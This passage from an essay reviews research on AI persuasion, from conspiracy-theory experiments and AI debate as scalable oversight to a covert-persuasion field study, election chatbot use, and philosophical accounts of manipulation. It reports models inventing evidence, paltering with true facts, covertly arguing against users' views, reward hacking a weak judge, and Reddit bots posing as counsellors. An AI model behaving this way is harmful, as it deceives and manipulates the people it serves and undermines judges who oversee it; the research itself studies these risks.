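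Character, or ethos, is also difficult to match with the experiments. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used a model to score persuasive messages for logos, pathos and ethos. Messages with more ethos were less persuasive, both among 32 people who talked to GPT-5 and in 750 earlier debates, while logos and pathos had no clear association with persuasion. But the paper's example of ethos cites what an emergency doctor said. Aristotle meant what a speech reveals about its own speaker, and a message could reveal a good deal about that without mentioning any authority. An AI also doesn't need much trust to persuade people. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments and found that conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by 10.7 points even among people with relatively low trust in AI, though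 they worked better on people who trusted it more.

Several of the petition strategies don't clearly fit any of the three appeals. Identity labelling relies on the listener's character instead of the speaker's. Asking for a small commitment before a larger one depends on the order of the requests, and a plan for when and where to sign is neither a reason nor a feeling. Cicero's duty to move the audience comes closest, but he meant stirring their emotions. Aristotle's theory concerns judgement, and his jurors and assembly members acted on theirs by voting once the speeches were over. Someone who supports a petition today still has to find the page and fill in the form, and may need help with that even when they are already persuaded.

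## Do true claims persuade better than false ones?

Aristotle thought they do. In the first chapter of the *Rhetoric* he says that true and better positions are nearly always easier to argue for and more convincing, so when one of them loses, its speaker is to blame. The argument seems to need three premises:

1. People have a fair natural sense of what is true.
2. A true position has better arguments available than a false one.
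3. The speakers on both sides are equally skilled.

The first premise is doubtful if listeners find invented evidence as convincing as real evidence. The second is doubtful if speakers who use only accurate evidence argue as persuasively for false conclusions as for true ones. The third is more a condition than a claim about the world, and it fails whenever the false side has better speakers. Researchers can roughly satisfy it by having the same language model argue both sides.

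Aristotle's own theory gives a reason to doubt that true claims persuade better. On his account, speakers argue from what the audience already accepts, so a true position has an advantage only if most of what the audience believes about the subject is true.

### A conspiracy theory argued both ways

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those whose rating fell between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory, as randomly assigned, and the participant rated their belief again. An automated fact-check found 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a model arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for a falsehood.

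The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed and instructions that allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Arguing for the theory therefore moved belief 1.5 points more (interval −1.0 to 4.0), so any advantage for the truth was probably no more than about a point.

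Participants also viewed the model more favourably when it argued for the theory. They rated its arguments stronger (4.1 out of 5, versus 3.8) and said it gave them more new information. They had all chosen a theory they found partly credible, so a model that argued against it was challenging their judgement.

The averages don't show that large changes of belief were more common when the truth was being argued. Arguing against the theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for it moved 7% that far. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. Some of the difference may come from the limits of the scale, though. The average starting belief was 55, so a typical participant could rise by 45 points or fall by 55, and anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40.

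Corrections worked well. If people had heard the case for the theory, the researchers told them after the experiment that the model might have used false information. A second model then read the conversation and rebutted the false claims. Belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Outside an experiment, a correction usually comes later, if at all, and whoever gives it rarely has a transcript of what the person was told.

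### Forbidding invented evidence

The second experiment used GPT-4o with its usual safeguards, which made almost no difference. The model still argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. In the third experiment, the researchers gave the same model a new instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Model | Rise when arguing for (points) | Fall when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
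|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The instruction cut the rise by nearly two-thirds and left the fall about the same. This is not a randomised comparison, because the researchers recruited people separately for each experiment, and those in the third were about eleven years younger on average than those in the second. However, age did not predict how much people's views changed, and recruitment alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference in the rise.

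The rise shrank for two reasons. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Often it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the other conversations, the model kept 64% of its earlier effect, or about 7.6 points. This weaker persuasion accounted for a little over half of the drop, and the conversations where the model didn't promote the theory accounted for the remainder. When Costello and colleagues left out the theories that the model wouldn't promote, the rise was still smaller than the fall, but only by 3.1 points (interval 0.1 to 6.1).

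These results support Aristotle's second premise more than his first. Someone arguing for a true conclusion can find real evidence for it, so a ban on invention barely weakens their case, while someone arguing for a false one loses much of their best material. But in the first two experiments, a case with far more false claims moved readers just as far as a mostly accurate one. The true side gained an advantage only when the instruction removed most of the false claims before anyone read them. This safeguard depends on whether the model can tell which claims are true and whether the person who writes the system prompt wants it to avoid false ones.

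### Misleading people with true statements

Even with the instruction, the model still raised belief in theories that were mostly false. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims in each experiment, arguing for the theory still raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. They call using true statements to create a false impression "paltering". A model can do this by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or putting two facts side by side as though they were connected.

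Suppose someone asks a model to argue that the council is hiding something about Hill Street. The model could write that councillors discussed the street in private, that they never published the minutes, and that the council's road engineer left a month later. All of this could be true even if the meeting was about the price of a piece of land, the council never publishes minutes of such meetings, and the engineer retired. Readers supply the premise that these events are connected, much as listeners in Aristotle's example supply the premise that everyone who breathes fast has a fever. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find no errors.

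### Newer models and what people would post

The fourth experiment tested four models that were among the most capable at the time, though their developers have since replaced them. All had their normal safeguards, and their instructions allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the researchers told them to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
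|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused in another 15.6%, so people who were supposed to hear the case for the theory ended up believing it less. The other three models mostly followed their instructions. When they argued against the theory, belief in it fell by 17 to 25 points.

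The share of claims that were false was about half as large for Claude as for Grok or Gemini, yet Claude raised belief by at least as much. The models differed in many other ways, but this fits the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that false claims add no more to persuasion than other claims do. A model that invents freely may be more persuasive only because it can make more claims.

Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The truth had a clear advantage on this measure. Among participants who heard the case against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Among those who heard the case for it, the share who would post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with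 Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases is clearly different from zero.

Costello and colleagues report that arguing against the theory had 28 times as much effect on posts as arguing for it. That figure includes GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory whatever its instructions. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, the ratio was about three. The pattern also held among people whose private belief had not moved towards the model's side. A likely reason is that being wrong about a conspiracy theory in public is more embarrassing than privately wondering about it. But nobody published anything, and people may be more careful with an imaginary post in a study than with a real one among friends.

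### When listeners already know something

People who are unsure about a subject are a hard test of Aristotle's first premise, because they may know little to check an argument against. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared questions that people felt unsure about with questions they felt sure about. Students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed some of them with a model that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Each question had two possible answers, and the students got 49% right, so their natural sense of the truth was no better than guessing.

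In the first experiment, on the questions students were least sure about, the model persuaded them 76% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. This difference could easily be chance. On questions where students were very confident, the results were closer to Aristotle's expectation that true claims persuade better. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, the model changed the minds of 84% of students who were confidently wrong and 57% of those who were confidently right.

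In the third experiment, some students got only a hint that named an answer and gave no reasons. These hints worked no better when the answer was right (25%) than when it was wrong (32%), whereas full conversations succeeded 81% of the time for the right answer and 48% for the wrong one. The truth's advantage therefore seems to come from the arguments rather than from the right answer looking more plausible, which supports Aristotle's second premise. The effect isn't steady, though, as the gap was only 65% to 59% in the experiment's first conversations.

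Students were also slow to notice that a model was unreliable. In the last conversation of the same experiment, the model always argued against an answer that the student had gotten right, with 95% confidence on average. It talked 48% of students out of their correct answer after being wrong in all four earlier conversations, and did no better (38%) after being right in all four. The model's earlier accuracy affected its success only when the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation. The unreliable model then succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the reliable one.

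The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human persuaders on questions that people felt sure about. The humans succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for right answers and 33% when arguing for wrong ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. GPT-5's success rate seems to have fallen less when it argued for wrong answers, though the two gaps are not reliably different. The humans did worst, at 26%, when they had to defend a wrong answer to a question they had answered correctly themselves.

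That last result is a problem for Aristotle's third premise, since a speaker's skill may depend on whether he believes what he is saying. Something similar may happen with models. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended the view they had given beforehand, although their arguments against that view got higher quality ratings in direct comparisons. The same model may therefore not argue both sides with equal skill.

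### Hearing both sides

Participants in these experiments heard only one side, whereas Aristotle's jurors heard both the accuser and the defendant. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI models argue for opposing answers before a judge, either a human or a weaker model. They wanted a way to supervise models with more knowledge than their supervisors, and they hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing it.

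*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with models that are now old, mainly GPT-4-Turbo. A judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

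| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several drafts and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. This made judges more accurate when two equally skilled debaters argued against each other, but less accurate when a single adviser argued unopposed. In the debates, accuracy rose because the method helped the debater with the right answer more than it helped the opponent.

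But this experiment gave true claims some advantage. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones, and judges were told to trust only those. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran the test on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They asked 68 people recruited online, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on the disease, to judge factual claims about it.

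Hearing two GPT-4o debaters raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while hearing a single adviser left it about the same (61.4% before, 60.0% after). The gains reported in the abstract, 15.2% for people with mainstream views and 4.7% for sceptics, compare debate with the single adviser. Relative to their starting accuracy, both groups gained about seven points from debate.

The single advisers in this study were also more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. Of the people who were wrong, 75% switched to the right answer when an adviser contradicted them, compared with 51% of people who were right and switched to the wrong one. Wrong advisers misled that many people even though the advisers had reference sources to cite and so were arguing under something like the accuracy instruction.

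In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar subjects such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no clear difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate looks large partly because that group started below chance. If they had forgotten their mistaken beliefs and guessed, they would have scored about 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which gives the final score a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 68%. Debate clearly moved people away from their errors, but because the interval includes 50%, the result doesn't establish that they ended up more accurate than chance.

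### When debate fails

Carro and colleagues also had models judge the debates, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger models already knew most of the answers, and the small ones may have been too weak to judge the arguments.

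*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more precise account. One model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic's opinion to rely on. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a judge that doesn't test a critic's objection learns little beyond the fact that the two sides disagree. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

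Judges can also favour longer arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding solutions that a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the trained model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training against the correct answers. But in early trials the critic's messages grew longer until it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a real error.

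A dishonest debater may also make an argument too complicated for anyone to refute in time, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls the "obfuscated arguments problem". An honest opponent may know that a long chain of reasoning leads to a false conclusion and still be unable to find the faulty step, so the judge has to weigh a detailed argument against a bare denial. Researchers have designed a form of debate that avoids the problem, but it works only for questions that break down into sufficiently stable smaller ones, and few of the questions that come before an assembly do.

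## Do the effects hold outside paid experiments?

Before an election, voters can hear from every side or ignore them all. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random for each person. They ran the experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

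In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 0–100 scale, and a model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters less. In Canada and Poland, models moved people who opposed a candidate about 10 points towards that candidate. American voters had already heard a great deal about Trump, so the models may have had less to add. Even so, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the effects as several times larger than those of typical political ads.

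Simon (2026) points out in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that the models persuaded mainly with relevant facts and evidence. But some of their claims were wrong, and in all three countries the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for candidates on the right.

These experiments measure the effect of talking to a persuasive chatbot, but not how many voters would start such a conversation without being paid or how soon they would leave it. Participants also didn't hear from a rival campaign's chatbot the next day, and much of the effect may fade before people vote, as it did over several months in the contest with expert humans. People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot probably follow politics more closely than people assigned to do so, and those who follow it closely tend to be the hardest to persuade.

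### Eight weeks with a covert chatbot

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users noticed immediately. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested what a company could achieve by being more careful. In their field experiment, a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on universal basic income.

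The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 1,422 of the 3,160 participants to the covert chatbot. The other 1,738 kept the ordinary one, and 632 of them had the openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The covert chatbot had instructions to wait until a conversation touched on a topic such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could then mention basic income and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. If the mention came in the chatbot's closing paragraph and a second model judged it forced, the software deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

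The researchers still paid participants, including $4 for every week with at least ten conversations. But people could talk about whatever they liked, so the experiment shows how often a political subject comes up when nobody assigns it. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then gave all participants a daily economics story and suggested topics about money and the economy. By the end, the covert chatbot had raised basic income with 60% of its users, in about 3.4% of its conversations.

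| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | −0.000 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, and only under the one-sided test the researchers had planned. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no clear effect. The one-point change in support for monthly payments has an interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it could easily be zero.

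### Why the covert arguments did so little

Many people never saw an argument, but that explains only part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised the chance of having at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60% exposure figure because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing its side. If the persuasion affected only people who received such an argument, the effect on them was

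*0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations*

or 0.068 with unrounded figures. That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. If the covert arguments had been as effective as the open conversation, the group average would have moved by 0.36 × 0.51 = 0.18 standard deviations. The chatbot's limited reach therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and the weakness of the arguments cut it to about a fifth of what remained.

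The arguments were short. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Receiving more of these arguments didn't seem to shift opinions more. The researchers used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the chatbot would have an opening to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted openings received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions didn't shift more than the other group's.

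The covert effect also had more time to fade. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but people who used the covert chatbot might have read its last argument weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to argue in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect on those who received an argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about twice the overall figure. These people weren't a random sample, so the comparison is only suggestive.

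An earlier test on the same platform also suggests that the effects fade. For just over a week in July, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised social media's effects on mental health or gave a balanced account. The chatbot that praised social media moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. The difference fell to 0.10 three weeks later and to 0.03 by the final survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The chatbot's instructions were hidden from participants in this test too, so secrecy alone doesn't make persuasion fail. Persuasion worked better when people had been told to discuss the subject.

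### Would users leave?

People with the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary one to say that it was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to keep using it (by 0.11 standard deviations, or 0.14 points on a five-point scale) and to recommend it to a friend (by 0.11 standard deviations).

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this could lose customers. To persuade more people, its chatbot would have to raise politics more often or argue harder, which users would be more likely to notice. The argument is reasonable, but the only evidence for it is what people said they would do. Users of the covert chatbot did not send clearly fewer messages, though the weekly payments gave everyone a reason to stay. Outside the experiment, someone who finds a chatbot slightly biased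 may still keep using it because it is good at writing code.

The experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Most Americans don't have firm views on basic income, and the subject fits into conversations about work and money more easily than abortion or immigration. The payments and suggested topics also created more openings for persuasion. The researchers expect an even smaller effect on a divisive issue or in a prominent election.

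A determined company could also do more than the researchers did. They changed only the system prompt, but a company could train its model to persuade or steer it towards slanted sources. It could have years to win users' trust, rather than the study's four weeks. The researchers also warned participants that they might encounter persuasive information, which a company wouldn't do.

### Reach multiplied by effect

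The number of votes any campaign gains is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by the share of them whose vote it changes. The table uses invented figures for an election with 100,000 voters.

| | Voters reached | Share who change their vote | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversation with a chatbot | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Short message | 60,000 | 0.5% | 300 |

The conversation is 20 times as effective on each person, but the message reaches 60 times as many people, so it gains three times as many votes. The campaign would have to get 3,000 people into conversations to gain the same number of votes.

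Getting people's attention also costs money. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching them, costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods. On these figures, a model saves a campaign only about a quarter to a half, even though it can produce another conversation for almost nothing.

A chatbot company can covertly persuade only the people who use its chatbot. Suppose that a quarter of voters use it and that it persuades one in a hundred of those users to switch candidates. Both figures are invented, though the second resembles the uncertain one-point change in the field experiment. The company would change 250 votes out of 100,000. Because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, 250 switches could overturn any lead of fewer than 500 votes. A small share of elections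 are that close.

### Texts from a campaign

Some campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions on how to talk to voters, and the model can then hold thousands of conversations a day. It records what people care about and sometimes tries to change their minds.

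One of the candidates was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia. Parsi was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lacked local consent, but wanted voters to feel listened to and decided that chatbots could help. Deep canvassing has a similar goal, and it did worse than simple instructions to persuade when models used it in the UK experiments. A campaign can still benefit from learning what worries voters, even if nobody changes their mind.

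Getting a reply was the main difficulty. Tadepalli cites a campaign that heard back from only 1.7% of the voters its chatbots texted. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. If that campaign had texted all 100,000 voters in the invented election, 1,700 would have replied, and 170 to 340 of them would have stayed for at least an hour. But much shorter conversations changed opinions in the UK experiments, so voters who left within the hour may still have been persuaded. If the chatbot had changed the votes of one in ten people who replied, a generous assumption, it would have gained 170 votes.

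The people who reply are also unlikely to be typical. Many may already support the candidate, so persuading them gains no votes. A text could still get them to vote or volunteer, as conversations with AI got supporters to sign petitions, but the reply rate doesn't measure how many people it led to do either.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

When a voter asks a chatbot how to vote, campaigns don't need to win the voter's attention first. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat named Taylor who asked Claude for progressive voter guides and help voting strategically. In the Los Angeles mayoral primary, Taylor wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican. Claude recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the city council member Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman advanced, and Pratt was eliminated.

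Claude was answering Taylor's question, which is quite different from covertly working against a user's views. But even an honest recommendation can be wrong. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots were recommending candidates and also getting facts about voting wrong.

Requests like Taylor's seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations that people in the United States had with Claude during one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations. Among participants in the basic income experiment, who were all registered voters, about 0.7% of conversations concerned the midterms.

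Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that about half a percent of Claude conversations in April and May were about politics, about the same share as home furnishing. Its category was narrower than the one behind Anthropic's 5.75% figure, so the difference doesn't show that interest in politics rose tenfold by September. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, while most produced an explanation, an analysis or a summary.

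Elections lead people to ask language models about politics more often. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May and had enough data with 22 states whose primaries came later. A primary increased the share of conversations about politics by about 20%. Eight states is a small sample, but only two of 210 topics rose more than politics did, and related subjects such as geopolitics and personal finance showed no similar rise.

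The increase in November was much larger. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. For judicial elections and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide.

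A chatbot's answer is likely to matter most in these contests. Someone choosing between two candidates for judge may know nothing about either, like the voters in Gorgias's election for state physician, and so have no opinion to change. The conversation also happens shortly before the vote, so its effect has little time to fade. Asking for information can have the same result as asking for advice, because the model has to select which facts to mention.

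All these usage figures except those from the basic income experiment come from Claude. In surveys by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos in March and April 2026, between 3% and 4.4% of US adults said they had used Claude in the past week. About half of US adults use some chatbot, according to a Pew Research Center survey that McQue cites. People who use other chatbots may ask about politics more or less often than Claude users do.

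### Is the persuasion missing?

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in ordinary life as it is in experiments, we should see the results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the midterms. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost heavily. If the ads had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

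This is good evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out an effect of a point or two. Polls can miss by four points for many reasons, and we don't know how Republicans would have done without the ads. The ads also don't test the effect of conversation, because a video made with AI can't answer a viewer's objections.

Tadepalli also points to foreign governments' attempts to influence public opinion. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying. OpenAI began publishing these reports in 2024, so the models are old, but a better model wouldn't have helped much if nobody was reading the posts. Undetected operations also wouldn't appear in the reports.

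He doubts that anonymous accounts posting slogans about AI policy have ever changed anyone's mind. He may be right, but asking people isn't a reliable way to find out, because readers of AI summaries and of metaphors about crime often underestimated how much the text had influenced them.

In one counterexample, researchers in Zurich secretly posted replies written by a model on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reports that the model's accounts did better than about 98% of the forum's users at changing people's minds. The people they persuaded weren't paid, but they had already agreed to listen, and getting people to listen is the hardest part of a campaign. The accounts also invented identities, including a trauma counsellor, to claim the authority of experience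 that a model doesn't have. Linch still gives more weight to the apparent lack of effects elsewhere, and estimates that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, lies between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional.

Simon argues that persuading people is easy once you have their attention, which is hard to get. The low reply rate to campaign texts supports this, as does the fact that the covert chatbot reached only a third of its users in five weeks. The argument is weaker for people who ask a chatbot about an election themselves, because they are already paying attention. There were far more of these conversations on Election Day than in September, and their number will probably grow as more people use chatbots. Velez and colleagues also warn that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election.

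Neither side has measured how chatbots affect real votes. People who think the danger is small can point to disappointing results, but without a comparison group they can't show what would have happened without AI. People who are more worried can point to strong effects from assigned conversations and a small effect from covert persuasion about basic income, but not to a field experiment in which a chatbot changed how people voted. The most important missing test may be one of voters who ask a chatbot about a little-known contest and get a slanted answer. The basic income experiment doesn't fill this gap, because the people in it were usually talking about something else.

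Campaigns could provide some of the evidence by choosing at random which voters their chatbots text. Public records would show whether those voters turned out more often than the others. Ballots are secret, so finding out whom they voted for would require a survey.

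## When does persuasion become manipulation?

The covert chatbot in the basic income experiment hardly changed anyone's opinion, but its users could still object that it had been secretly instructed to argue against them. Many people would call this manipulation and mean it as a criticism. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from force and rational persuasion, but they disagree about what makes an influence manipulative.

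### Four accounts

One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. This would fit a subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking, if such advertisements worked, but it doesn't fit a guilt trip, because someone who gives in to one has usually thought about it. Joseph Raz's looser version, that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", covers too much if it includes every influence that isn't strictly rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of dressing up for a job interview, which makes a good impression but is poor evidence of what someone is like every day.

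Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use people's reasoning instead of bypassing it. They exploit a person's ability to act on reasons to make that person act on them badly. A job candidate who wears a smart suit to an interview probably isn't trying to do this. But Renzo also needs to explain which reasons count, since a person's interests, moral duties and beliefs can favor different choices.

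*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery account of manipulation as the most influential. In 1996, Robert Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. By these ideals, a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the decision. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous even though his wife is faithful.

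However, a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone until they give in hasn't tricked them. In 2025 Noggle widened his account of manipulation to include any influence that works by inducing a mistake. This covers the nagging if the parents make the mistake of buying the phone against their own better judgement, but not if they sensibly decide that some peace is worth the money.

Nagging is easier to explain if manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. In a 1986 book on medical consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Iago is a counterexample, because he can deceive Othello without pressuring him. Most philosophers who describe manipulation as pressure reply that pressure is only one form of it. That accounts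 for Iago but doesn't explain what pressure and trickery have in common.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as "hidden influence". In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulators exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. This account fits the covert chatbot well, but it fits nagging and guilt trips less well because they are hard to miss. One reply is that manipulators hide their purpose, even when their influence is visible. This is true of Iago, who poses as a friend, but not of the teenager, whose purpose is obvious.

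Susser and colleagues also argue that manipulation undermines people's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* objects that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy.

Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will work. Shlomo Cohen thinks cases of manipulation only resemble one another to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence people object to, and whether that feature is really a problem. In difficult cases, these questions are often more useful than a definition.

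### Fear, framing and one-sided arguments

Pictures of smoking-related diseases frighten smokers, often without telling them anything new. On Noggle's account, they aren't manipulative, because fear is appropriate when the danger is real. This is more sensible than treating every non-rational influence as manipulative. The story of the girl pulling her brother away from a van on Hill Street would be manipulative if the resident had invented it or used it to make a safe road seem deadly.

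Framing is harder to judge because a speaker often can't avoid it. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die from it. Even if she gives both figures, one has to come first. Some philosophers conclude that choosing a frame on purpose isn't manipulative. The Encyclopedia answers with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview. He can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse deliberately bumping a rival candidate out of the door.

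The example shows that an unavoidable influence can still be wrong when someone uses it deliberately, but not that every deliberate choice of words is wrong. A surgeon who gives both figures and puts the less frightening one first leaves the patient well informed. A surgeon who mentions only survival to get the patient to agree is relying on the patient not to think about the 10% who die.

A true but one-sided argument can be honest or manipulative, depending on who the audience thinks is speaking. Jurors know that an advocate represents one side, and they will also hear the other. The same speech from a supposedly neutral adviser would mislead them. Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. But readers of a one-sided text can inspect only the reasons it includes.

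People may expect a summary of search results to be balanced, but the AI search summaries that Xu and colleagues tested were one-sided. Some stressed harms and others stressed benefits, and participants rated those that stressed harms as more useful.

A long series of claims raises a different problem. In the contest with human experts, the AI made a fact-checkable claim roughly every 23 seconds, so a participant could have checked any one claim but not all of them. If the claims are accurate and relevant, making them this quickly is no more manipulative than giving a dense lecture.

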